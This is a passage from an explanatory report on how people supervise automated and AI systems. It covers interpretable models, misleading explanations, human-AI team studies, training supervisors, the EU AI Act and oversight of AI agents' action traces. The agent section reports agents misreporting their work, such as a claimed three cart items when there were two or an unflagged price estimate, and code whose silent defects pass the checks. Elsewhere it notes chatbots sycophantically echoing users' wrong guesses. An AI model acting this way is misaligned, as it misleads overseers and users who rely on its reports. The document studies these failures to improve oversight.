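A larger λ increases the penalty for new errors. In these tests, a moderate λ made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but larger values reduced accuracy noticeably.

### Seeing how a simple model works

People might also catch more of a simple model's errors because they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula. The formula used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Every group saw the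 same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input formula followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better on average by accepting the predictions unchanged.

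The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they knew about the model, and seeing the formula made no difference. In the fourth, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the price, unless a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

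Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The formula also had no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so readers had to think of it themselves. The participants were members of the public using one kind of model, and the three-bathroom apartment was invented and had no true price. Still, the experiments are good evidence that designers cannot assume people will catch more errors just because a model is short and visible.

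A readable model did help the researchers find errors. They used the formula's weights to design apartments that it would get wrong, which would have been harder with a black box, a model whose workings people cannot see or follow. They were experts with time to look for errors before anyone relied on the model, so readability may be more useful for testing a system than for supervising it case by case.

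### How much accuracy simplicity costs

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and argues that designers often don't have to choose between them. Her argument is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or number of arrests. When such data is well prepared, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones.

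Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. An algorithm found three rules that are about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
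- anyone with more than three earlier offences

Simple rules also leave less room for mistakes in the data. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, a form with 130 factors has at least one mistake 73% of the time (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), while a form with three has at least one 3% of the time. Judges who read the rules can also see that they leave out how serious the current charge is, and can consider it themselves. COMPAS doesn't include it either, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

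Being able to interpret a model can help people make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more accuracy by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

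Recent comparisons on structured data are less favourable to the simplest models. *TabArena* (2025) reports how much lower the best method's error on a dataset is than each other method's, as a percentage of that other method's error. This gap averaged about 31% for linear models and 6% for the leading complex model. The share of B's errors that its supervisor must catch is calculated the same way, so supervisors would have to catch roughly 31% of a linear model's errors to match the best complex model running alone. The figure is approximate because TabArena does not always measure error as the share of wrong answers. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a large pretrained network now leads TabArena's overall ranking, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, so the gap is unlikely to have narrowed.

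Rudin's position has two good defences against these figures. First, a benchmark with fixed data leaves out the cycle of interpreting results and improving the data, which is where the New York team made its gains. Second, other interpretable methods can do better than linear models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks, so a designer who gives up after trying one simple model may have missed a much better one.

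Some newer models are a compromise. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that came within 0.2% of its opaque counterpart's accuracy across 55 datasets. Each prediction is a weighted average of past cases, and the user can see the weights. But a neural network still determines which past cases count as similar, so the user can inspect only the last step.

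Rudin's argument does not apply as well to images, language and other unstructured data. A single pixel or word has no fixed meaning, as a column like "age" does, so there is no obvious way to build a short rule from them. *Transparent AI* (2025) accepts that simple models can do as well as complex ones where the relationships are simple, but warns that they may fall further behind on complex, high-dimensional data. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that designers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Simple models fall even further behind on language, because no list of rules can summarise a contract or repair a program as well as a language model can. Designers of language systems can realistically only limit what the system may do and make its errors more regular.

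### Why a later explanation may be wrong

Many designers keep the complex model and add a second program that explains its outputs. Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model.

This objection does not apply to every simplification. Engineers can verify that a Heymann and Degani user model, though simpler than the machine, is correct for its task. Nobody can check an explanation of a large neural network in this way.

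A small example shows how an explanation can mislead. Suppose that collision-avoidance software gives a danger score of 10 when there is both fog and heavy traffic, and 0 otherwise. Fog and heavy traffic each occur half the time, independently of each other. A common kind of explanation works out the average effect of each input and adds the effects up:

| Conditions | Actual score | Score according to the explanation |
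|---|---|---|
| Fog and heavy traffic | 10 | 7.5 |
| Fog only | 0 | 2.5 |
| Heavy traffic only | 0 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −2.5 |

A navigator who reads this explanation will wrongly believe that fog alone makes the software more cautious. A better choice of effects would not help. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proves that when the inputs are independent, this method gives the best possible summary that adds up separate effects. That guarantee does not hold when inputs are related, as they usually are in real data. The paper also reports that some widely used measures of explanation quality scored a deliberately damaged explanation better than the intact one.

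An explanation can also match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them, which will mislead a supervisor about which failures to expect. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same scores.

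Other explanations are too incomplete to be useful. Some programs highlight the part of a photograph that an image classifier relied on, but don't show how the classifier used that part. In one of Rudin's examples, the highlighting looks nearly the same whether it explains why the photograph might show a husky or why it might show a flute.

### Recent evidence on human-AI teams

A supervisor adds accuracy only if the person and the system together do better than the system alone, and on average such teams have not done so. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53, where g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples). But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The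 same researchers' 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern (g = 0.64 and −0.23).

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. If the decision had two options and people corrected a third of the AI's errors, they would have gained 9 percentage points. To end up 4 points below the AI, they would then have had to lose 13 points by overriding nearly 18% of its correct outputs.

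In the 2026 analysis, people improved more compared with working alone when the AI gave explanations. This is weak evidence that explanations improve supervision, because people would also improve by accepting more advice from an AI that is better at the task than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The analysis also relied on AI agents to select the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers' checks of that work were small.

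Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found a possible reason why explanations so often fail to help. Only ten of the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis had any condition that gave people the correct answer after each case.

| Explanations from the AI | Team compared with the better of person and AI (g) | Number of results |
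|---|---|---|
| Without the correct answers afterwards | −0.31 | 148 |
| With the correct answers afterwards | 0.3 | 24 |

The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied the feedback, so some other difference between the studies may explain the result. But the pattern is plausible, because an explanation can suggest when an AI might be wrong, and people need to see outcomes to find out whether the suggestion is right. Marvin's users saw the outcome after every object. Many supervisors learn it late or never, so somebody has to teach them the system's weaknesses in advance.

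Averages over such different tasks cannot settle the choice between two particular systems. A designer has to measure c and f for both, with the people who will do the job. The test has to be long when errors are rare. Observing 100 errors would take about 2,000 outputs from system A, or 1,250 from system B. A's supervisor would make only about 10 wrong overrides in those 2,000 outputs, so chance could easily reverse a result as close as the one between A and B. Planting extra errors would shorten the test, but it would probably exaggerate c, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

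## Training supervisors and its effect on team performance

A training course can teach supervisors several different things, and people who have learned one of them may still lack the others. For the ship's collision-avoidance software, they might look like this:

| What training supplies | Example | What the navigator can then do |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | It assumes that other vessels keep their course and speed | Predict a mistake that nobody has seen yet |
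| When it fails | It often misses small wooden boats in heavy rain | Watch more closely at the right times |
| How to check it | Compare the green circles with the radar echoes | Find the error in a particular output |
| Practice in taking over | Avoid a ferry after the software has turned too late | Act quickly and correctly |
| Joint practice | Run through encounters with the software and the rest of the watch | Anticipate what the software and the crew will do |

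### Explaining how the system works

Kieras and Bovair showed that people operate a device better when they know how its parts connect, but their device gave no advice. Pharmer and colleagues studied a task closer to supervision in the first of their two ship-steering experiments. Before starting, students learned that the aid advising them weighed the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and the collision regulations.

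The explanation seems to have mattered most when the aid correctly recommended a left turn, which the regulations discourage. Students followed this advice 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment where the aid did not account for the regulations. Someone who knows that the aid accounts for the regulations can infer that another factor outweighed them.

The change in the aid itself could also account for this difference. The article gives two compliance rates for left turns in the earlier experiment, 48% in the results and 63% in the introduction, perhaps because they cover different sets of trials. If 63% is the right comparison, the explanation did not increase compliance with left turns.

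The evidence on performance is contradictory. The article's abstract states that the explanation improved performance, but according to the general discussion, the ships passed each other at about the same distance as before. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that the aid may have been only slightly better than an unaided person. If so, following it more often could not have helped much.

In the second experiment, confidence ratings made no significant difference. Students who saw them followed 75.3% of the turn advice, compared with 72.2% for the others, and steered no more safely. More accurate ratings might have helped more, because these ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid was right on 59% of hard problems and on every easy one.

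### Meeting real failures in training

Telling trainees that a system can fail takes almost no effort. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether such a warning is enough. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, half of them saw the aid make some wrong diagnoses, while the rest were only told that it might fail.

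People who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. About one participant in five, or roughly five people, eventually followed a wrong diagnosis, and they had generally checked less than the others. These cases are too few to show whether the training prevented such errors.

Manzey's group obtained clearer evidence in 2012 with 88 engineering students and a similar simulation. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the other 44. Among the students who worked longest with the aid, the early failure raised the share of necessary readings they checked from 92% to 97%. They were still checking more after 20 correct diagnoses, when their trust in the aid had largely recovered.

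Of the 11 students who followed the last diagnosis, which was wrong, five had looked at all the readings that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. A trainer could try to prevent this by having students say what a reading should be before they look at it, so that a mismatch is harder to overlook.

The benefit of experiencing a failure in training is also quite specific. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) exposed trainees to a different failure, in which the aid raised no alarm although something had broken. Trainees operated a simulated spacecraft life-support system and had to click to see each reading, so the researchers could count how often they checked. The researchers analysed results from 23 people.

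| Measure | Only warned | Met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute with no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings checked after a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

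Trainees whose practice included missed alarms became much better at noticing faults without an alarm, but no better at catching wrong diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more, but did not make them look for faults when the aid gave no alarm. A course for navigators would therefore need to include both a boat that the software overlooks and one that it detects but misclassifies.

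The people who had only received a warning did nearly as well as the others by the second missed alarm. They had evidently learned the same lesson from the first one, and the training is meant to let that first failure happen in a simulator. Each group had only about a dozen people, but a difference between 80% and 18% is too large to attribute to chance.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

Most drivers of partly automated cars receive no training beyond the owner's manual. In *The Evolution of Mental Model, Trust and Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) had 51 people read a correct, incomplete or idealised description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The participants then used the system on three simulator drives over six weeks. They gradually corrected their mistaken ideas about problems they encountered. But they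 tended to forget limitations that they had read about and never encountered, so they lost knowledge of rare failures.

Even drivers who remember a limitation may not act on it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. The drivers knew the system had limits and that they were responsible for supervising it, and the car reminded them to watch the road. After about half an hour, the car approached an obstacle it would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but these drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

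*Should I Take Over?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2019) also reported a null result. Some drivers were given information about the car's abilities and limits, like that in a car manual, but it did not help them decide when to take over. To use such information, drivers have to recognise within a few seconds that the road ahead matches a description they have read.

Practice has worked better than reading, at least for the easier task of responding to a prompt. *Get Ready for Automated Driving Using Virtual Reality* (Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda, 2018) compared a user manual with practice in a simulator or a virtual-reality headset. The 60 participants then drove a simulated car that sometimes asked them to take control. Those who had practised responded faster. Because the car told them when to take over, the experiment does not show whether practice helps people notice an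 error the car has missed.

### Practising with the system

People in a crew often learn one another's jobs, so that each can anticipate what the others will do and need. Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this method, called cross-training, to a person and a robot in 2013. The person placed screws in a board, and the robot drilled them in. Some people prefer to place all the screws first, while others want the robot to drill each one as soon as it is placed.

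Training took place in a virtual version of the task and alternated between two phases. In the first, the person and the robot did their own jobs, and the robot's program updated its estimate of what the person would do next. In the second, they swapped roles, so the person did the drilling and saw the task from the robot's position. The program inferred from the person's drilling when the person wanted the robot to drill.

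Nikolaidis and Shah compared cross-training with a standard method in which the person rates each of the robot's actions as good or bad. Thirty-six people took part, and after training they did the task with a real robot. In the cross-trained teams, the person and robot spent 71% more time working simultaneously, and the person spent 41% less time waiting. These people also trusted the robot more.

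Extra trust helps a supervisor only if the robot is reliable. The participants worked alongside the robot and did not have to catch its errors, so the experiment shows that joint practice makes teamwork smoother, but not whether it improves supervision. It may well do so, because someone who knows what the robot normally does next is more likely to notice when it does something else. Swapping roles changed both the robot's program and the person's knowledge, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

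In a simulator, a navigator could swap roles with collision-avoidance software, choosing the manoeuvres while the software marks where it would have chosen differently. Each difference would show the navigator either a mistake in the software or a gap in their understanding of it. An experiment could easily compare this training with ordinary instruction.

### Teaching people where an AI model errs

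Trainers cannot briefly explain the inner workings of a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more), but they can teach people the kinds of question it often gets wrong. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that automates this. The program groups similar cases, looks for groups in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and has a language model describe each group. People then learn these descriptions as rules about when to rely on the AI.

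The lessons made people more accurate on an image task but not when a language model helped them answer exam questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They measured whether a pattern is worth teaching with two quantities:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern

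High coverage means the pattern accounts for many of the model's errors, while a high error ratio means there is good reason to doubt the model when a case fits the pattern. The pattern "difficult questions" might cover nearly every error, but it also covers so many correct answers that the warning is of little use. Stringham and colleagues considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model is wrong on at least one in three cases that fit it.

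On school mathematics problems, five skills met this standard for an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill met it for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of errors. Even a person who had learned that pattern perfectly would have had no warning of nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. This kind of lesson may therefore help less with better models, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The dataset's labels might also miss more specific patterns.

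The automatic descriptions were also part of the problem. Mozannar and colleagues' program recovered the known patterns only moderately well. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

Stringham and colleagues then tested the lessons on 20 people, using the exam questions and descriptions from the earlier experiment plus a few extra questions. For each question, people decided only whether they would use the AI. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 made better decisions, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88). The earlier experiment had instead measured how many questions people and AI answered correctly together, and a person who recognises that an AI is likely to be wrong may still not know the answer. A supervisor who can stop the system or call an expert benefits from recognising the risk even without knowing the answer.

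The lesson made people worse at judging some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, although it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not quite fit. The experiment had no comparison group, and people judged the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, so repetition may explain some of the gain. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends, and those without graduate training in computer science gained more.

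### AI-literacy lessons and warnings

AI-literacy lessons explain in general terms how AI works and where it goes wrong. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a text of this kind to a randomly chosen group of high-school students. All the students, including those who had not read the text, then solved mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong advice. Those who had read the text adopted it no less often than the others, and they ignored more of the correct advice.

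General warnings can have the same effect. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that became less accurate during the experiment. TRR 318, the German research centre behind the work, reports in *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* that urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

The formula for team accuracy shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its supervisor catches 40% of its errors and overrides 1% of its correct outputs. After a warning, the supervisor catches 60% of the errors but overrides 4% of the correct outputs.

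Before the warning: 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 − 0.90 × 0.01 = 93.1%

After the warning: 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 − 0.90 × 0.04 = 92.4%

The supervisor catches 50% more errors, but the team is less accurate. Catching an extra 20 percentage points of the errors improves the team's accuracy only if the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden rises by less than 2.2 points, because the AI produces nine correct outputs for every error. The warning could still be worthwhile if missed errors do much more harm than wrong overrides. A lesson that teaches people which outputs to doubt can avoid this trade-off, unlike one that makes them doubt everything.

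Showing people failures might also make them less willing to use an AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people decided whether to use an AI to make diagrams after errors had been planted in 10%, 30% or 50% of its work. People who saw more errors used it less, which is sensible if the work they saw was representative. A trainer who shows a year's failures in one afternoon should therefore tell trainees how rare those failures are.

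*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that, after a lesson, middle-school students became better at judging an AI's answers in a science task and their scores rose modestly. It did not test whether the improvement lasted.

Training can also improve the questions people ask an AI. If a user mentions a wrong guess, a chatbot may repeat it, and the user may take this as confirmation. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that such errors worsened both the AI's advice and people's final results. Lessons in AI literacy and prompt writing reduced the AI's direct copying of users' wrong rankings, but users' errors still affected its answers. A supervisor who wants a second opinion from an AI should therefore ask for it before giving their own.

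### Forgetting and refresher practice

All these benefits fade if people do not use what they learned. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined earlier studies and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow the normal curve, the average person then does worse than about 92% of people did just after training.

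Pilots retain some flying skills better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display.

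In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. Flying by hand maintains control skills, but the computer may still do the navigation. Pilots also need practice in working out where they are and which instrument is wrong, since these are the skills that faded most.

Airport security screeners can practise during ordinary work. Their X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag and notify the screener afterwards that it was artificial. Screeners therefore see simulated threats far more often than real ones occur, and find out at once whether they missed any. The supervisor of an AI that sorts documents could practise in the same way with planted mistakes, provided that the system removes them before anyone acts on them. On a ship, a false manoeuvre could be dangerous, so this kind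 of practice belongs in a simulator.

### Overconfidence and updates

Trained supervisors may overestimate how much they have learned. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* (Neuroscience News) describes a study in which everyone who used ChatGPT overestimated their own performance, and people who knew more about AI did so even more. This does not prove that training causes overconfidence, because people who know more about AI may differ in other ways, but it is a reason to test trainees on real errors and show them their scores.

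Asking trainees how much they trust the system is a poor substitute for such a test. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between trust and following the aid's advice was only 0.45, so trust accounted for about a fifth (0.45² ≈ 0.20) of the variation between people in how often they followed it.

Updates can also make training outdated. A supervisor trained on the old version's failures has to relearn which cases the system gets wrong, as Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line workers did, and may defend the old lessons more firmly because a trainer taught them. A developer can reduce the problem by running the old test cases on the new version and, before the update, sending supervisors a list of the kinds of case it now gets wrong. If the list is long, supervisors need new practice before they resume work.

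### Training as an excuse for poor design

Companies have a reason to treat a design fault as a training problem, because a course may be cheaper than redesigning the system and they can blame trained supervisors who miss an error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces over-reliance to users, technical design and organisations. Training mainly addresses the causes that lie with users.

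Safety engineers usually prefer to remove a hazard or build in protection against it, and to rely on training only for what remains, partly because a design change reaches everyone and does not wear off. If a display labels two modes alike, every operator must remember the difference every day, including those who are tired or new, until someone changes the label. Training also cannot give supervisors information that the system does not show them. Pilots of the 737 MAX lacked training about MCAS, but the more reliable remedy was to compare the two angle-of-attack sensors.

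Some lapses are not design faults, because designers cannot foresee everything and no display can make an operator steer well in an emergency without practice. Testing well-trained people under realistic conditions can help show whether the design is at fault. If many of them still make the same mistake, as the drivers on the test track did after instructions and reminders, more of the same instruction is unlikely to help and the design needs to change.

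### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates both design and training. Three of the four articles that matter most here apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications. The Act calls an organisation that develops a system its provider and one that uses it a deployer. As adopted in 2024, the articles require the following:

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
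|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to give staff a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as possible |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets deployers interpret the output, and instructions that state its accuracy, its limits and the known conditions that create risks |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of over-reliance, interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
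| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that would remove this duty from companies and only require the Commission and the member states to encourage AI literacy. The proposal kept the separate requirement in Article 26 that overseers of high-risk systems have suitable training.

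The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. As the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13, 14 and 26. For systems in listed uses such as recruitment, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

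Article 13 would give trainers much of what they need to teach people about when a system fails. Article 14 is weaker on over-reliance, because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, people who had only received a warning knew the aid could fail, but most still missed the first fault that came without an alarm. Article 26 requires training but does not require it to include practice with failures, or specify what share of errors an overseer must catch afterwards. A deployer that wants competent overseers will have to set that standard itself and retest them after long gaps in practice and after major updates.

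## Supervising AI agents through their action traces

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little human input, using tools such as a web browser. A large language model chooses the steps, and engineers can't predict its choices from a list of rules. A supervisor therefore can't learn a rule for the agent's behavior, as a navigator can learn that the collision-avoidance software assumes other ships will keep their course and speed. The steps also vary from one task to the next, so the supervisor can't learn one correct sequence and watch for departures from it.

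The supervisor mainly sees a finished product, such as a report or a changed program, and an action trace, which records the agent's steps and stated reasoning. Suppose someone asks an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The agent opens a website, fails to find the price for a five-year-old, estimates it and works out a total. The total looks just like a correct one. The trace may mention the estimate, but only among dozens of lines about clicking and scrolling.

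An agent is more likely to make a serious mistake during a longer task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, the agent finishes without one only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). When the agent does make a serious mistake, it usually does so in only one of the 50 steps.

### Errors that people miss in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies, and the aquarium question was one of the tasks in the first. Twelve employees of a large technology firm supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. They could edit its plan, take over the browser, and read a trace with summaries and screenshots.

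Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated the child's ticket price. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

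Participants found the trace wordy, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after doing something else. Several checked it only if the final answer looked odd, so they wouldn't catch a plausible guess at a ticket price. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

A shorter trace might help, depending on what the designer keeps. In the second study, twelve people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written justification with clickable citations, and a "specification". The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for part of the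 difference.

People most often said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. For example, an agent might search for a price, fail to find it, and then estimate it, which is a fairly sensible plan. A flowchart shows this plan clearly but makes it easy to overlook the bad step, which is the estimate.

### Faster checking and more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Clicking an item brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

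| Measure | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Reported accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%. The counts in the first two rows, which follow from the paper's averages, show that the whole gain came from participants accepting two more right answers. They caught no more errors than before. The Western Australian experiments with uninhabited vehicles found much the same pattern in far larger samples.

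These findings are all tentative because there were so few participants. The time saved on errors that participants caught is a medium-sized effect (g = −0.65), but its 95% interval includes zero. The rise in confidence among participants who were wrong is larger (g = 0.85), and its interval only just excludes zero.

The ticks may explain that rise, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The researchers wrote the notes by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

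### Tests that don't reveal the defect

Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read about it. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

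Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply accepted the code. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The table shows how far people got across all the tasks with silent defects and what each stage could look like in the refund task.

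| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 | In the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 | Run the supplied example again |
| Tested a risk that the requirements raise | 40 | Try a cancelled charge |
| Obtained evidence of the defect | 35 | Enter a charge and an equal refund, and get a balance above zero |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 | Realise that the balance should be zero |
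| Fixed the defect | 26 | Correct the refund rule and test it again |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The biggest drop comes between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, people checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five other tasks, they had the evidence but misread it, as some of Manzey's students did with readings that contradicted a diagnosis.

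Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured supervision by counting clicks and prompts could easily reward people who miss defects.

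After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but they aimed them better and understood the results better. Practice with the setting may explain some of this improvement, but the result fits the evidence that people learn to check by encountering real failures.

Supervisors may not remember the lesson of a single failure for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

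Skill at the underlying work seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall rate of 28 in 71 shouldn't be applied to other work, since success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

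### How developers watch agents at work

Outside the laboratory, developers seem to supervise agents mostly before and after they work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviewees set limits in advance, agreed on a plan with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. They mostly gave it small tasks, so there was little to watch.

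Supervisors found the result hard to review because they hadn't written the code, and each correction could mean reading all of it again, so they relied on shortcuts. Many assumed the agent had followed its plan, which it may not have done. Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was right, but code can pass its tests and still contain defects. One gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though both could have made the same mistake.

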